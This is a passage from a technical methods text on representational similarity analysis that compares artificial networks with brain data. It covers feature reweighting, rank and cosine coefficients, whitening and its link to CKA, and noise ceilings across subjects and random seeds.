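The same group and Katherine Storrs later tested whether image-recognition networks could explain the judgments as well as the human labels did (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*). They used 92 images and two networks, the 8-layer AlexNet and the 16-layer VGG-16, both trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They fitted one weight per feature map (a single learned filter applied across the whole image) in the early, convolutional layers, and one weight per unit in the last three layers.

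Two of AlexNet's layers have 4,096 units each, but the 84 training images form only 3,486 pairs, so non-negative least squares alone would have been badly underdetermined. The researchers added a ridge penalty, which keeps weights small by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the fitting error, and chose its strength by holding out further images from the training set.

Fitting the weights raised the scores of most late layers but not those of the early and intermediate ones. In both networks, the last layer explained the judgments best. AlexNet's last layer scored higher than every feature target, and VGG-16's scored higher than all but the one with the full list of features. The full category target scored higher than every layer of both networks, as did the targets built from basic categories ("face") or broad ones ("living"), but not the one built from narrow categories such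 as "great dane". Combining the full category target with the last layer did not raise its score, and combining it with either of the two preceding layers lowered it.

This result does not show that the networks lacked the information that people use, because the task itself may have favoured categories. Jozwik and colleagues report that 15 of the 16 participants said they had arranged the images by category, and most used shape and colour only within the groups. The category labels also came from people, who had been asked for the same kind of groups that the participants later formed.

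An earlier study that compared networks with judgments of animal pictures had found larger gains from reweighting. Jozwik and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arose because that study tested its weights on held-out pairs instead of held-out images. In the earlier study, the fitted VGG-16 representation was also consistently worse than the original at classifying animals in new images.

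### Reweighting every unit

Kaniuth and Hebart (2021), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, tested the approach more widely and published software for it. Their version works with similarities. If x and y are two activation patterns over p units, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their Pearson correlation is

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₚyₚ) / p

Feature-reweighted RSA gives each unit its own weight β:

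(β₁x₁y₁ + β₂x₂y₂ + … + βₚxₚyₚ) / p

Ridge regression fits the weights on four-fifths of the images, and the remaining fifth is used to test them. Kaniuth and Hebart compared seven layers of each of three networks with eight sets of brain or behavioural data, for a total of 168 comparisons. Reweighting significantly improved the fit in 119, made it worse in 8, and had no significant effect in 41. When they shuffled the image labels, the scores averaged about zero, so the fitting does not produce a match where there is none.

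Reweighting also changed which network scored highest. Before reweighting, ResNet-50's correlation with early visual cortex averaged −0.01 across its layers for a set of 118 images, compared with 0.08 for AlexNet. After reweighting, with the same networks and brain data, ResNet-50's average rose to 0.21, and it scored significantly higher than AlexNet in four of the seven layers. In a simulation where the better of two models was known, ordinary RSA scored the worse one higher, and reweighting corrected the ranking.

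Unlike the earlier studies, Kaniuth and Hebart allowed negative weights in their main analyses. A negative β makes two stimuli count as less similar when a unit responds to them in the same way, which rescaling the unit could not do. They accept that weights should be non-negative when each feature is a distinct property such as colour or orientation. But they argue that individual network units don't each represent a distinct property, and that a negative weight can offset something that other units over-represent. A subset of analyses with non-negative weights gave similar results, so allowing negative weights probably matters little for their conclusions. In a handwritten target, where each feature is supposed to mean something, a negative weight could not be sensibly interpreted.

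The same method can reweight the voxels of a brain scan instead of the units of a model. Reweighting voxels from higher visual cortex raised the correlation with similarity judgments of 92 images from 0.21 to 0.41. Kaniuth and Hebart recommend this for testing whether a brain region and a model have anything in common, but advise against it for ranking models. If one model only separates faces from everything else, the fit may give most of the weight to a small cluster of face-selective voxels, and this simple model could then score higher than a richer one that has to account for the whole region.

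### Should the weights be fixed or fitted?

The best argument for fitting is that a target with fixed weights can fail for a trivial reason. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two networks that have both learned to detect edges. One has about the same number of units for each orientation, while the other, because of a quirk in its training, has most of its units tuned to a single orientation. Both contain the same features, but they predict very different distances. Without fitting, a researcher might reject the second network as a model of the visual system even though it has "the right features in the wrong proportions".

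On the other hand, the proportions are sometimes the hypothesis. The veridical target for orientation predicted stronger responses to the orientations that are most common in nature. If a researcher fitted the weight of each orientation to the data, the target would no longer include this prediction, and a good fit would no longer support it. Kaniuth and Hebart make the same point with faces rotated in three directions. In their example, a target that combines the three directions in a fixed way is one hypothesis, and reweighting them replaces it with another.

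Fitting also makes the scores of different networks more similar. A fixed target with weights of 3 for colour and 1 for shape scores 1 on the network in which colour adds 3 to the squared distance and shape adds 1, but only 0.35 on a second network in which these numbers are swapped. A fitted target scores 1 on both, so we can tell from the fitted weights, but not from the score, whether a network mostly separates colours or shapes.

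Storrs and colleagues found this kind of convergence in real data. They compared nine image-recognition networks, from 8 to 201 layers deep, with scans of IT from 24 people viewing 62 images. They reduced each layer to 100 components, fitted non-negative weights to the components and then to the layers, and tested the result on new images and new people. Fitting improved the match by 124%, after which all nine networks performed about equally well. They concluded that what the networks have in common matters more than their differences. However, the networks may differ in ways that matter, and the fitting may have removed those differences. Comparing fitted scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

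ResNet-50's lead after reweighting shows that convergence isn't inevitable. Fitted weights also did not improve the scores of the 27 older models, so Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that these models lacked features that IT emphasises. When they weighted the layers of a deep network together with three classifiers trained on its features, the score reached 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the best single layer. Part of that gain came from the classifiers, which the researchers had trained to separate animals, faces and bodies because they knew that IT does so.

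Using fixed weights therefore tests whether the system emphasises the features to the degree that the hypothesis predicts, while fitting the weights tests whether some weighting of those features can reproduce the system's geometry. Storrs and colleagues suggest using unfitted networks to study whether visual experience explains the mix of features in the brain, and fitted ones to study how complex a region's features are.

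Khaligh-Razavi, Henriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Fixed versus mixed RSA*, recommend testing both the original features and their linear transformations. Their results show why a good fitted score still needs scrutiny. With a full linear map, their network's score reached the noise ceiling in the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (2021) objects that the ceiling there was just below 0.2, so less than 4% of the variance could be explained.

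For handwritten targets, testing both equal and fitted weights takes almost no extra work. If a target performs best both ways, as categories did for the similarity judgments, the ranking does not depend on the choice of weighting. If it performs best only after fitting, the researcher should report the weights and check whether they stay similar across sets of training stimuli. A compromise is to fit one weight for each group of related features, such as one for colour and one for shape. A property then no longer counts for more just because it has more labels, and there are so few weights that overfitting is much less likely.

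## Tied predictions and the choice of correlation coefficient

A binary target assigns the same value to many stimulus pairs, and correlation coefficients treat such ties differently. Two researchers with the same measured RDM and the same two targets can therefore disagree about which target fits better if one uses Spearman's coefficient and the other uses Kendall's.

### Five coefficients

Each RDM has n entries, one per stimulus pair. The target RDM's entries are t₁ to tₙ, and the measured RDM's entries are d₁ to dₙ. R is the rank of an entry within its own RDM. Tied entries each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

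- Pearson's r: Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]
- Spearman's rho: Pearson's r computed on the ranks R(tᵢ) and R(dᵢ)
- Kendall's tau-a: (C − D) / N
- Kendall's tau-b: (C − D) / √[(N − Tₜ)(N − T_d)]
- rho-a: 12 ΣR(tᵢ)R(dᵢ) / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1) / (n − 1)

Kendall's coefficients compare every entry with every other entry, so n entries give N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. C is the number of pairs with the same order in the target and the measured RDM, and D is the number with opposite orders. Tₜ is the number of pairs tied in the target, and T_d is the number tied in the measured RDM.

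The last coefficient, rho-a, is the average Spearman correlation over all possible ways of breaking the ties. A formula gives this average directly, without random sampling. Maurice Kendall described rho-a in 1948, and Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues proposed it for RSA in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023). Without ties, rho-a equals Spearman's rho and tau-a equals tau-b.

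### Six distances

Four stimuli form six pairs. Suppose their true dissimilarities rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and noise scrambles the three smallest, so that the measured ones rank 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6. A graded target predicts the true order. A binary target predicts only that the first three pairs are less dissimilar than the last three, as it would if three of the stimuli formed a category that excluded the fourth.

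| Target | Spearman | tau-b | rho-a | tau-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded (true) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Binary | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Spearman's rho and tau-b are higher for the binary target, while rho-a and tau-a are higher for the true one. If the measured dissimilarities were exactly 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 and 6, Pearson's r would equal Spearman's rho and would also be higher for the binary target.

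The reason is easiest to see with Kendall's coefficients. There are 15 comparisons. The binary target predicts an order for the nine comparisons between one of the first three pairs and one of the last three, and it gets all nine right. It predicts ties in the other six, so its C − D is 9. The graded target gets the same nine right, plus four of the other six, and gets two wrong, so its C − D is 13 − 2 = 11.

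Tau-a divides each target's net number of correct comparisons by the total of 15, which gives 9/15 = 0.60 for the binary target and 11/15 = 0.73 for the graded one. Tau-b divides the binary target's 9 by √(9 × 15) = 11.6 instead, which raises its score to 0.77. The six ties lower the binary target's score under both coefficients, but less under tau-b. The graded target would have to get five of the six extra comparisons right to beat the binary target on tau-b, but only four on tau-a.

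Spearman's rho and rho-a differ in the same way. For the binary target, both have a numerator of 13.5, the sum of the products of the ranks' deviations from their mean. The denominator of rho-a is 17.5, the sum of squared deviations of six untied ranks. The denominator of Spearman's rho is √(13.5 × 17.5) = 15.4, which is smaller because tied ranks are less spread out.

A binary target cannot reach 1 on tau-a or rho-a, however well it fits. With 16 stimuli in four categories of four, it predicts the outcome of only 2,304 of the 7,140 comparisons, so its tau-a cannot exceed 0.32, and its rho-a cannot exceed 0.48. A tau-a of 0.3 would therefore be almost perfect for this target but poor for a graded target without ties. Raw scores also can't be compared across coefficients.

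### When the true geometry loses

In the six-value example, the true target lost because of one unlucky scramble. In *Kriegeskorte Advanced topics talk RSA Workshop 17 Feb 2015*, Kriegeskorte (2015) compared a true target with a simplified one that predicted ties wherever the order was hard to determine. The true target won more often under tau-a than under Pearson, Spearman, tau-b or tau-c (another variant of Kendall's coefficient).

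The simulation with 92 images by Nili and colleagues shows that the error can also be systematic. They constructed 92 patterns in a 100-dimensional space and added Gaussian noise to simulate 12 subjects. As described earlier, the true geometry won significantly when they used tau-a. When they scored the same data with Spearman, two categorical targets significantly beat the true geometry. All three then fell within the range of the noise ceiling, so a researcher who didn't know the true geometry would have had no reason to doubt the categorical targets. Spearman also favoured categorical targets in real scans of four people, although the true geometry in that case is unknown.

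Bad luck would tend to average out over 12 subjects, so a likely explanation is that ranking distorts a clustered geometry. If the true dissimilarities are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, their ranks are evenly spaced, as if the step from 1.1 to 1.2 were as large as the step from 1.2 to 3.0. If noise then shuffles each group of three almost at random without mixing the groups, the true target's Spearman correlation averages only slightly above 0.77, while the binary target always scores 0.88. Testing more subjects would only make the binary target's misleading advantage more statistically significant.

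Tau-a and rho-a avoid this error. Whenever the larger of two true dissimilarities is even slightly more likely to be measured as larger than as smaller, the true target gains on average from the comparisons that the binary target leaves tied, and the two targets score equally on the rest. The true target therefore has a higher expected score than any version of itself that merges neighbouring values. Pearson's r, which uses the actual values instead of ranks, is less of a problem here than Spearman's correlation. The true and binary targets correlate at 0.997, so the true one still scores slightly higher on average, but the margin is so small that it will often score lower in a single dataset.

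### If the truth is binary

Tau-a guards against ranking a simpler model above a detailed true one, but not against ranking a model with made-up detail above a simple true one.

Suppose the true geometry is the binary split, and a competing target has the same split plus an arbitrary order within each group of three. Noise shuffles the measured order within each group but leaves the split intact. Each group can be ordered in 6 ways, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely outcomes.

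| Coefficient | Binary truth ahead | Level | Arbitrary detail ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| rho-a | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Spearman | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| tau-b | 86% | 0% | 14% |

On tau-a and rho-a, the two targets score the same on average, because an arbitrary order is right as often as it is wrong. Collecting more data doesn't help separate them, since it only brings the average difference closer to zero. If a researcher tries five rivals with different random detail on one dataset, there is an 89% chance that at least one scores higher than the true target.

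Spearman and tau-b do better here because the way they treat ties penalizes detail. But the size of the penalty depends on how many ties the target contains, not on how noisy the data are. It applies equally to invented detail and to real detail that noise partly hides, which is why the same coefficients failed in the simulation by Nili and colleagues.

When researchers compare a detailed target with its binary version on tau-a, the difference between the scores is therefore more informative than which score is higher. This difference equals the detailed target's net success on the tied comparisons, divided by N. If it isn't reliably above zero, there is no evidence for the detail, and researchers should prefer the simpler target even if the detailed one has a higher score.

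An artificial network that always gives the same activations for the same input has no measurement noise, so even tiny differences between distances have a stable order. Suppose a layer has almost collapsed its categories, with distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 within them and 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 between them. A graded target that numbers these distances 1 to 6 in order scores 1 on every rank coefficient, while the binary target scores 0.60 on tau-a. On Pearson's r, the binary target scores above 0.999 and the graded one 0.89. Both results are correct, but the ranks would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the layer has a simplex geometry, because they give a difference of 0.01 the same weight as the gap between the categories.

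### Using the sizes of the distances

Nili and colleagues recommended ranks because a brain scan may distort the distances between neural patterns. They argued that unless a researcher can model this distortion, it is safer to assume that a target predicts only the order of the distances. With ranks, for example, it does not matter whether the measured distances are squared, because squaring does not change their order.

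The argument is weaker for artificial networks, where researchers can read the activations directly. And when a target does predict the sizes of the distances, ranks discard part of the prediction. Pearson's r keeps more of it, and cosine similarity, which also uses the zero point, keeps the most:

cosine = Σtᵢdᵢ / √(Σtᵢ² × Σdᵢ²)

In this example, four stimuli form two categories of two, with measured squared distances of 1 within a category and 2 between categories. The three targets below predict tight categories, loose categories and no categories.

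| Target (within, between) | Pearson | Cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight categories (0, 1) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Loose categories (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No categories (1, 1) | undefined | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Pearson correlation can't distinguish the first two targets. Cosine similarity can, because it treats the 0 in a binary target as a prediction that members of a category are identical. Researchers who use binary targets usually don't intend that prediction. Here it lowers the score of the binary target with the correct categories below that of the target with no categories.

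The table also shows that a cosine close to 1 means little by itself, because any target that predicts some distance between stimuli that really differ will score above zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, therefore suggest comparing every target with a baseline in which all stimuli are equally far apart, as in the last row of the table.

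Cosine also needs a meaningful zero point, so brain data require cross-validated distances, which noise does not inflate. Pearson's r can remove the inflation from ordinary distances, but only if noise inflates every pair's distance equally. Diedrichsen and colleagues demonstrated this with four stimuli and two binary targets, one grouping stimuli 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, the other 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. They simulated pure noise that was slightly correlated (0.15) between neighbouring stimuli, as can happen when a scanner records the responses in a fixed sequence. With Pearson's r on ordinary distances, the first target fit better in 77% of the simulations, although neither target was true. With cosine on cross-validated distances, each target fit better half the time.

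However, cross-validation makes the distances more variable, especially with few repetitions. When the noise was independent across stimuli, Pearson's r on ordinary distances more often identified which of these two targets was correct.

### Whitening

All the coefficients so far treat the entries of an RDM as independent, but entries that share a stimulus are not. If noise shifts the measured pattern for a mug, it can change the mug's distance to every other object. When the noise is independent and equally strong for all stimuli, and there are no true differences, the estimated distances from the mug to a banana and from the mug to a chair correlate at 0.25. The two difference vectors correlate at 0.5 because they share one of their two patterns, and squaring turns this into 0.25. Distances that don't share a stimulus are uncorrelated.

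Whitening corrects for this overlap. Let V be a table with a row and a column for each stimulus pair. Up to a constant, it has 4 on the diagonal, 1 where two pairs share a stimulus and 0 elsewhere. The whitened cosine is

tᵀV⁻¹d / √(tᵀV⁻¹t × dᵀV⁻¹d)

where t and d are the lists of target and measured distances. The whitened Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting the mean from each list. The correction can also be built into the fitting of feature weights, by minimising (d − t)ᵀV⁻¹(d − t) instead of the ordinary sum of squared errors.

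Whitening mainly gives less weight to the overall level of the distances. Noise that raises or lowers all distances together is the most common kind, and its variance relative to other noise grows with the number of stimuli. With 40 stimuli, its variance is 40 times that in most other directions. In the table above, the target with no categories matches the data only in the overall level, so whitening drops it from second place to last.

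Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whitening in simulations based on three brain-scan experiments, two with finger movements and one with 92 images. Whitening clearly increased how often the analysis picked the correct target, often almost to the level of a likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible method when its assumptions about the noise hold. In the group's earlier simulations, ignoring the correlations had led to 3% to 12% fewer correct choices than that test. The benefit of whitening grew with the number of stimuli, even when the researchers only relabelled repetitions in the same data as new stimuli.

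They conclude that whitened measures never do worse than the standard ones, but later results from some of the same researchers are mixed. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues that resampled recordings from mouse visual cortex, whitened measures did better on average, but unwhitened ones identified some brain areas more easily. In their simulations with the layers of an image-recognition network, the rank coefficients did at least as well as unwhitened Pearson and cosine, so using ranks may do little harm unless the alternative is a whitened measure.

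The statistical case for whitening also depends on the measurements being noisy, and a network with fixed activations has no such noise to correct. Whitening still changes the scores, as the four-stimulus table shows, but choosing whether to whiten then means deciding which aspects of the geometry should count.

### The link to centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often compare network layers with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which seems at first to be a different method. It starts from similarities instead of distances. For a matrix A with one row of activations per stimulus, subtract the mean of each column and compute the inner product of every pair of rows, which gives a table G_A. Do the same for a second matrix B. The CKA of the two is

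Σ(G_A × G_B) / √(ΣG_A² × ΣG_B²)

where the products and squares are taken entry by entry and the sums run over the whole table.

Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that this is exactly the whitened cosine of the two RDMs, provided that the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean ones and V assumes independent, equal noise. The reason is that each squared distance is a sum of entries of G:

d(i, j) = G(i, i) + G(j, j) − 2G(i, j)

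Distances that share a stimulus share one of these entries, and whitening undoes the overlap that this creates.

Reporting CKA is therefore a way of doing RSA with a particular comparator. For example, the CKA between a layer's activations and a table of category labels, with one column per category and a 1 for membership, is the whitened cosine for the usual binary target, so the same cautions apply. In the four-stimulus example, the CKA between the data and four equidistant points is 0.87, although those points contain no category structure. A CKA of 0.87 with some target is hard to interpret without the score of such a baseline.

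### Which coefficient for which target

The Python library rsatoolbox implements all of these measures. Its documentation page, *Comparing RDMs*, orders them by how much they assume about the distances. Among the rank coefficients, it recommends tau-a or rho-a, because Spearman, tau-b and tau-c all favour tied predictions. The library's developers now prefer rho-a because it is much faster to compute than tau-a, which involves 8.8 million comparisons for 92 images. These recommendations and the advice of Diedrichsen and colleagues give roughly the following guide.

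| What the targets predict | Suitable comparator |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the distances, with ties in at least one target | rho-a or tau-a |
| Only the order, with no ties in any target | Spearman also works |
| The relative sizes of the gaps, but not the zero point | Pearson, preferably whitened |
| The ratios of the distances, including the zero point | Whitened cosine, on cross-validated or noise-free distances |

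All targets in a comparison need the same coefficient, so the guide applies to the set as a whole. If a binary target is compared with a graded one, Spearman is not acceptable, even though the graded target has no ties. A binary target belongs in the first row if it predicts only that items are closer within categories than between them, and in the last row if it predicts collapsed categories.

Computing both rho-a and Pearson's r is worthwhile for a network without measurement noise. If they pick different targets, as they did for the nearly collapsed categories, the researcher should look at the distances themselves, because the finer differences among them may be consistent but tiny.

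Software defaults don't follow this guide. In rsatoolbox, the default is the unwhitened cosine, and the "kendall" option computes tau-b, as does Matlab's built-in Kendall function. Users have to request tau-a or rho-a by name. MNE-RSA, another Python package, uses Spearman by default and offers tau-a as an option, according to its *Source code for mne_rsa.rsa*. A paper that reports only "Kendall's tau" may therefore have used tau-b, which favours binary targets, and readers have to check the code to learn whether its ranking of targets depends on the ties.

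## Noise ceilings for brains and for networks

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have gone. A target that scores 0.4 on brain data may be almost exactly right if noise in the scans stops any target from scoring much higher. On clean data, the same score would mean that the target misses most of the structure. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score that the true geometry would reach on the same data. Many studies express it as two bounds, which Nili and colleagues included in their toolbox.

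### The two bounds

Suppose N people see the same stimuli, and each person's RDM is the sum of a geometry that they all share and some independent deviations. Standardise every RDM to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If any two people's RDMs correlate at r, the shared geometry has a variance of r and the deviations have a variance of 1 − r. The covariance between the shared geometry and one person's RDM is also r, so their correlation is

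r / √(r × 1) = √r

If single-subject RDMs correlate with one another at 0.25, the true geometry correlates with each subject's RDM at 0.50, the square root of 0.25. The second correlation is higher because only one of the two RDMs is noisy. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) derives the same square-root relationship for repeated brain-scan trials of one stimulus.

Researchers don't know the true geometry, so they substitute the subjects' average RDM. For the upper bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the mean RDM of all N subjects and average the results. No RDM, including the true geometry, can do better on these subjects, because a target's average correlation with the standardised RDMs is proportional to its correlation with their mean. But the mean includes a little of each subject's own deviations, so the bound overestimates how well the true geometry would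 do.

For the lower bound, researchers correlate each subject's RDM with the mean of the other N − 1 subjects. That mean still contains the others' deviations, which don't help to predict the subject left out, so on average it scores worse than the true geometry. (In a single dataset, the true geometry can fall below the lower bound by chance.)

With many stimulus pairs, the expected values are:

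- Lower bound: r / √[r + (1 − r)/(N − 1)]
- True geometry: √r
- Upper bound: √[r + (1 − r)/N]

For r = 0.25, this gives:

| Subjects | Lower bound | True geometry | Upper bound | Upper bound if the data were pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Schütt and colleagues explain the bounds as two scores of a single, overly flexible target that has a free value for every stimulus pair. Fitting this target to all the subjects and scoring it on the same subjects gives the upper bound. Leaving out each subject in turn, fitting the target to the rest, and scoring it on the subject left out gives the lower bound.

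The last column of the table shows why the upper bound can mislead in small samples. With pure noise, r is 0 and the upper bound is 1/√N, so five subjects with nothing in common still produce an upper bound of 0.45. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) points out this bias. The lower bound would be about 0 in that case, so readers can detect the problem from the wide gap between the bounds, but only if a study reports both.

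If two brains arrange the stimuli differently, the noise ceiling calculation treats the difference as noise, even if both scans are perfect. Repeated scans of the same person would separate measurement noise from real differences between people, but not every experiment has them. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), which predicted brain responses directly instead of comparing RDMs, had to estimate its ceiling from the variation between participants because no participant saw the same stimulus twice. Such a ceiling applies to claims about what people share, so a target built for one individual could legitimately exceed it.

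### Reading a score against the ceiling

If a target falls clearly below the lower bound, it misses something that the subjects share, and Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model. If it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they advise improving the experiment, because one can't tell from the data what is still wrong with the target. The lateral occipital cortex result described earlier, where a network reached a ceiling just below 0.2, is an example of the second case.

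Under the assumptions above, a target's expected score is its correlation with the true geometry multiplied by √r, so dividing the score by √r estimates that correlation. A target that scores 0.25 under a true ceiling of 0.50 has a correlation of 0.5 with the true geometry, so it explains a quarter (0.5²) of the reliable variance.

Many papers report scores as a percentage of the noise ceiling, which depends on whether they divide by the lower or upper bound. With five subjects, a score of 0.30 is 79% of the lower bound but 47% of the upper one. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* divides by the lower bound, then checks the result by correlating each model with the group's mean RDM and dividing by the square root of that mean's reliability, 0.732. The two methods ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.985). The best model explained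 21% of the reliable variance, and people's ratings of the scenes explained 1.3%.

A score can also rise as a percentage of the ceiling without any improvement in the target. If the score falls from 0.20 to 0.18 while the ceiling falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the score rises from 50% to 60% of the ceiling. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) found this kind of problem when it trained networks to make different subjects' neural representations more similar. As the weight on the similarity objective rose from 0 to 30, the RSA score fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the gap between the score and the ceiling's lower bound shrank by 0.057 because the bound fell further, by 0.074. Papers should therefore report the raw score and the ceiling alongside any ratio.

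### Targets that reach the ceiling together

A target can reach the noise ceiling without matching the true geometry. With r = 0.25 and five subjects, a target needs a correlation of only 0.76 with the true geometry to reach the ceiling's lower bound. Two targets can both do this while correlating at just 0.14 with each other, because each may capture a different part of the true geometry. With 50 subjects, they would have to correlate at 0.88 or more. Two models that both reach the noise ceiling in a small study may therefore represent nearly unrelated hypotheses.

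Two properties that are correlated across the stimulus set, such as size and familiarity in the earlier example, can both reach the noise ceiling no matter how many people take part.

Subjects may also share an artefact if they all see the stimuli in the same order, which violates the derivation's assumption that their deviations are independent. Noise that carries over between neighbouring stimuli, as in the earlier simulation, then produces the same spurious pattern in every RDM. This pattern raises both bounds, and a target that describes the stimulus order could reach the ceiling. Giving each subject a different random order makes this noise independent across subjects.

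### Matching the ceiling to the analysis

A ceiling computed with one coefficient can't be used for scores from another. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a true ceiling of 0.50 on Pearson's r corresponds to 0.33 on tau-a. A tau-a score of 0.32 would look low against the Pearson ceiling, although it is almost at the tau-a ceiling.

The best average RDM also differs between coefficients. Before averaging, researchers standardise each subject's RDM for Pearson, convert it to ranks for Spearman, and scale it to unit length for cosine. No efficient method finds the best RDM for tau-a, so Schütt and colleagues' toolbox approximates it with the average ranks, and a target could score slightly above the resulting upper bound. Rho-a has an exact solution, which is another reason to prefer it.

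A matched ceiling also makes it easier to interpret targets with ties. A binary target for 16 stimuli in four equal categories can't score above 0.32 on tau-a. If the true geometry is binary, subjects agree only on the comparisons that the target predicts, and the rest are determined by noise. The true ceiling is then also at most 0.32, so a target that scores 0.32 accounts for all the structure that can be explained.

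For fitted targets, the ceiling has to be computed from the same held-out stimuli as the score. In the study of 96 images by Jozwik and colleagues, each test set had eight images and 28 distances. If those eight happen to be mostly animals, their distances vary less than those in the full set, and even the true geometry will correlate with them less strongly. A ceiling computed from all 4,560 distances would then make the fitted target look worse than it is. If a researcher fits separate weights for each subject, the upper bound no longer applies, because it holds only for a single RDM shared by all subjects.

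Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, compared 19 audio networks with brain scans of two groups, of 8 and 20 people, who had listened to 165 everyday sounds. In each of ten random splits, they used 83 sounds to pick the best layer of each network and the other 82 to score it. They computed the noise ceiling on the same 82 sounds by correlating each participant's RDM with the mean RDM of the other participants.

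Most of the networks scored slightly higher than a standard filter model of the auditory cortex, but all were well below the ceiling. Tuckute and colleagues used only the ceiling's lower bound, which tends to be too low, so the real shortfall is probably larger than their figure suggests. The scores support their conclusion that no network fully accounts for the geometry of the brain responses, but this analysis did not reweight the units, so it doesn't show that the networks lack the right features.

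Recent work on language models computes noise ceilings in different ways. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* computes both bounds, for brain responses and for similarity judgments. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) computes a separate leave-one-out ceiling for each subject. All of these ceilings describe variation between people. They don't measure how much the network's own geometry would change if it were retrained.

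### What counts as a repeat for a network?

An artificial network usually has no measurement noise, so two RDMs of the same inputs correlate at 1, and its noise ceiling is 1. This ceiling is correct for a claim about that one network and those exact inputs, and any target that scores below 1 misses real structure in the network's distances. But few hypotheses are meant to predict every distance exactly, so a score below 1 is unsurprising.

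Researchers usually want to make a broader claim, for example that language models place numbers on a logarithmic scale. To get a ceiling for such a claim, they have to vary something that should not matter if the claim is true. They can choose from several such things, and each gives a different ceiling.

| What varies between repeats | What a target at the ceiling accounts for |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The geometry shared by networks trained in the same way |
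| Checkpoint | The geometry that persists through part of one training run |
| Paraphrase | The geometry of one network that survives rewording |
| Prompt template | The geometry of one network that survives a change of context |

The same formulas apply, with seeds or templates in place of subjects. Suppose a layer's RDMs correlate at 0.9 between checkpoints, 0.7 between seeds and 0.5 between templates. The ceilings are then 0.95, 0.84 and 0.71. A target that averages 0.70 in all three analyses accounts for nearly all the structure that is stable across templates, but it misses some that is shared across seeds. The missed structure might depend on the wording of the template, which every seed has learned to process in a similar way. A reader therefore can't judge a score of 0.70 without knowing whether the ceiling was computed across checkpoints, seeds or templates.

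### How much networks differ between seeds

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier, All-CNN-C, that differed only in their random initial weights. The copies were about equally accurate (84.4% to 85.9%). Their RDMs for 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten categories, were very similar in the early layers but shared only 44% of their variance in the last layer. Training networks on entirely different images of the same categories produced a comparable drop.

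Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, using small GPT-style models of an artificial language. They trained ten copies to predict the next word and ten to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The correlations between copies in both studies imply the following ceilings for single networks.

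| Representation | Correlation between seeds | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C, last layer, correlation distance | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The same layer, Euclidean distance | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The same layer, category averages, correlation distance | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Next-word models, both hidden layers | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Grammaticality models, both hidden layers | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

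Changing only the distance measure raises the All-CNN-C ceiling from 0.82 to 0.93. The level of detail also matters. The arrangement of the ten categories relative to one another is similar across copies of the network, but the arrangement of images within each category is much less so. A hypothesis about categories can therefore score high across seeds, while one about the order of items within a category may fit one copy very well and fail on the next.

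Comparing networks trained from different seeds would therefore show whether the tiny but stable differences within a nearly collapsed category, which raise rank coefficients, come from the training method or from the particular initial weights.

Correlations between seeds also help interpret a low score between two kinds of network. Yang and colleagues found that the next-word and grammaticality models correlated at only 0.08 in each hidden layer. Both kinds of model vary between seeds, so the ceiling is the square root of the product of their between-seed correlations, or about 0.74. Seed variation can't explain the gap between 0.08 and 0.74, so the training objectives must have produced different geometries.

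When the network serves as a model of the brain, its seed variation also lowers the score. Suppose the geometry shared by all next-word models matched the brain's exactly, and people's RDMs correlated with one another at 0.25. A noise-free target would score 0.50, but a single next-word model would be expected to score 0.50 × 0.84 = 0.42. Averaging the RDMs of ten copies would raise this to 0.49. Nili and colleagues warn against formally comparing candidates that contain different amounts of noise. The warning applies when a handwritten target is compared with a single trained network to support a claim about the training method.

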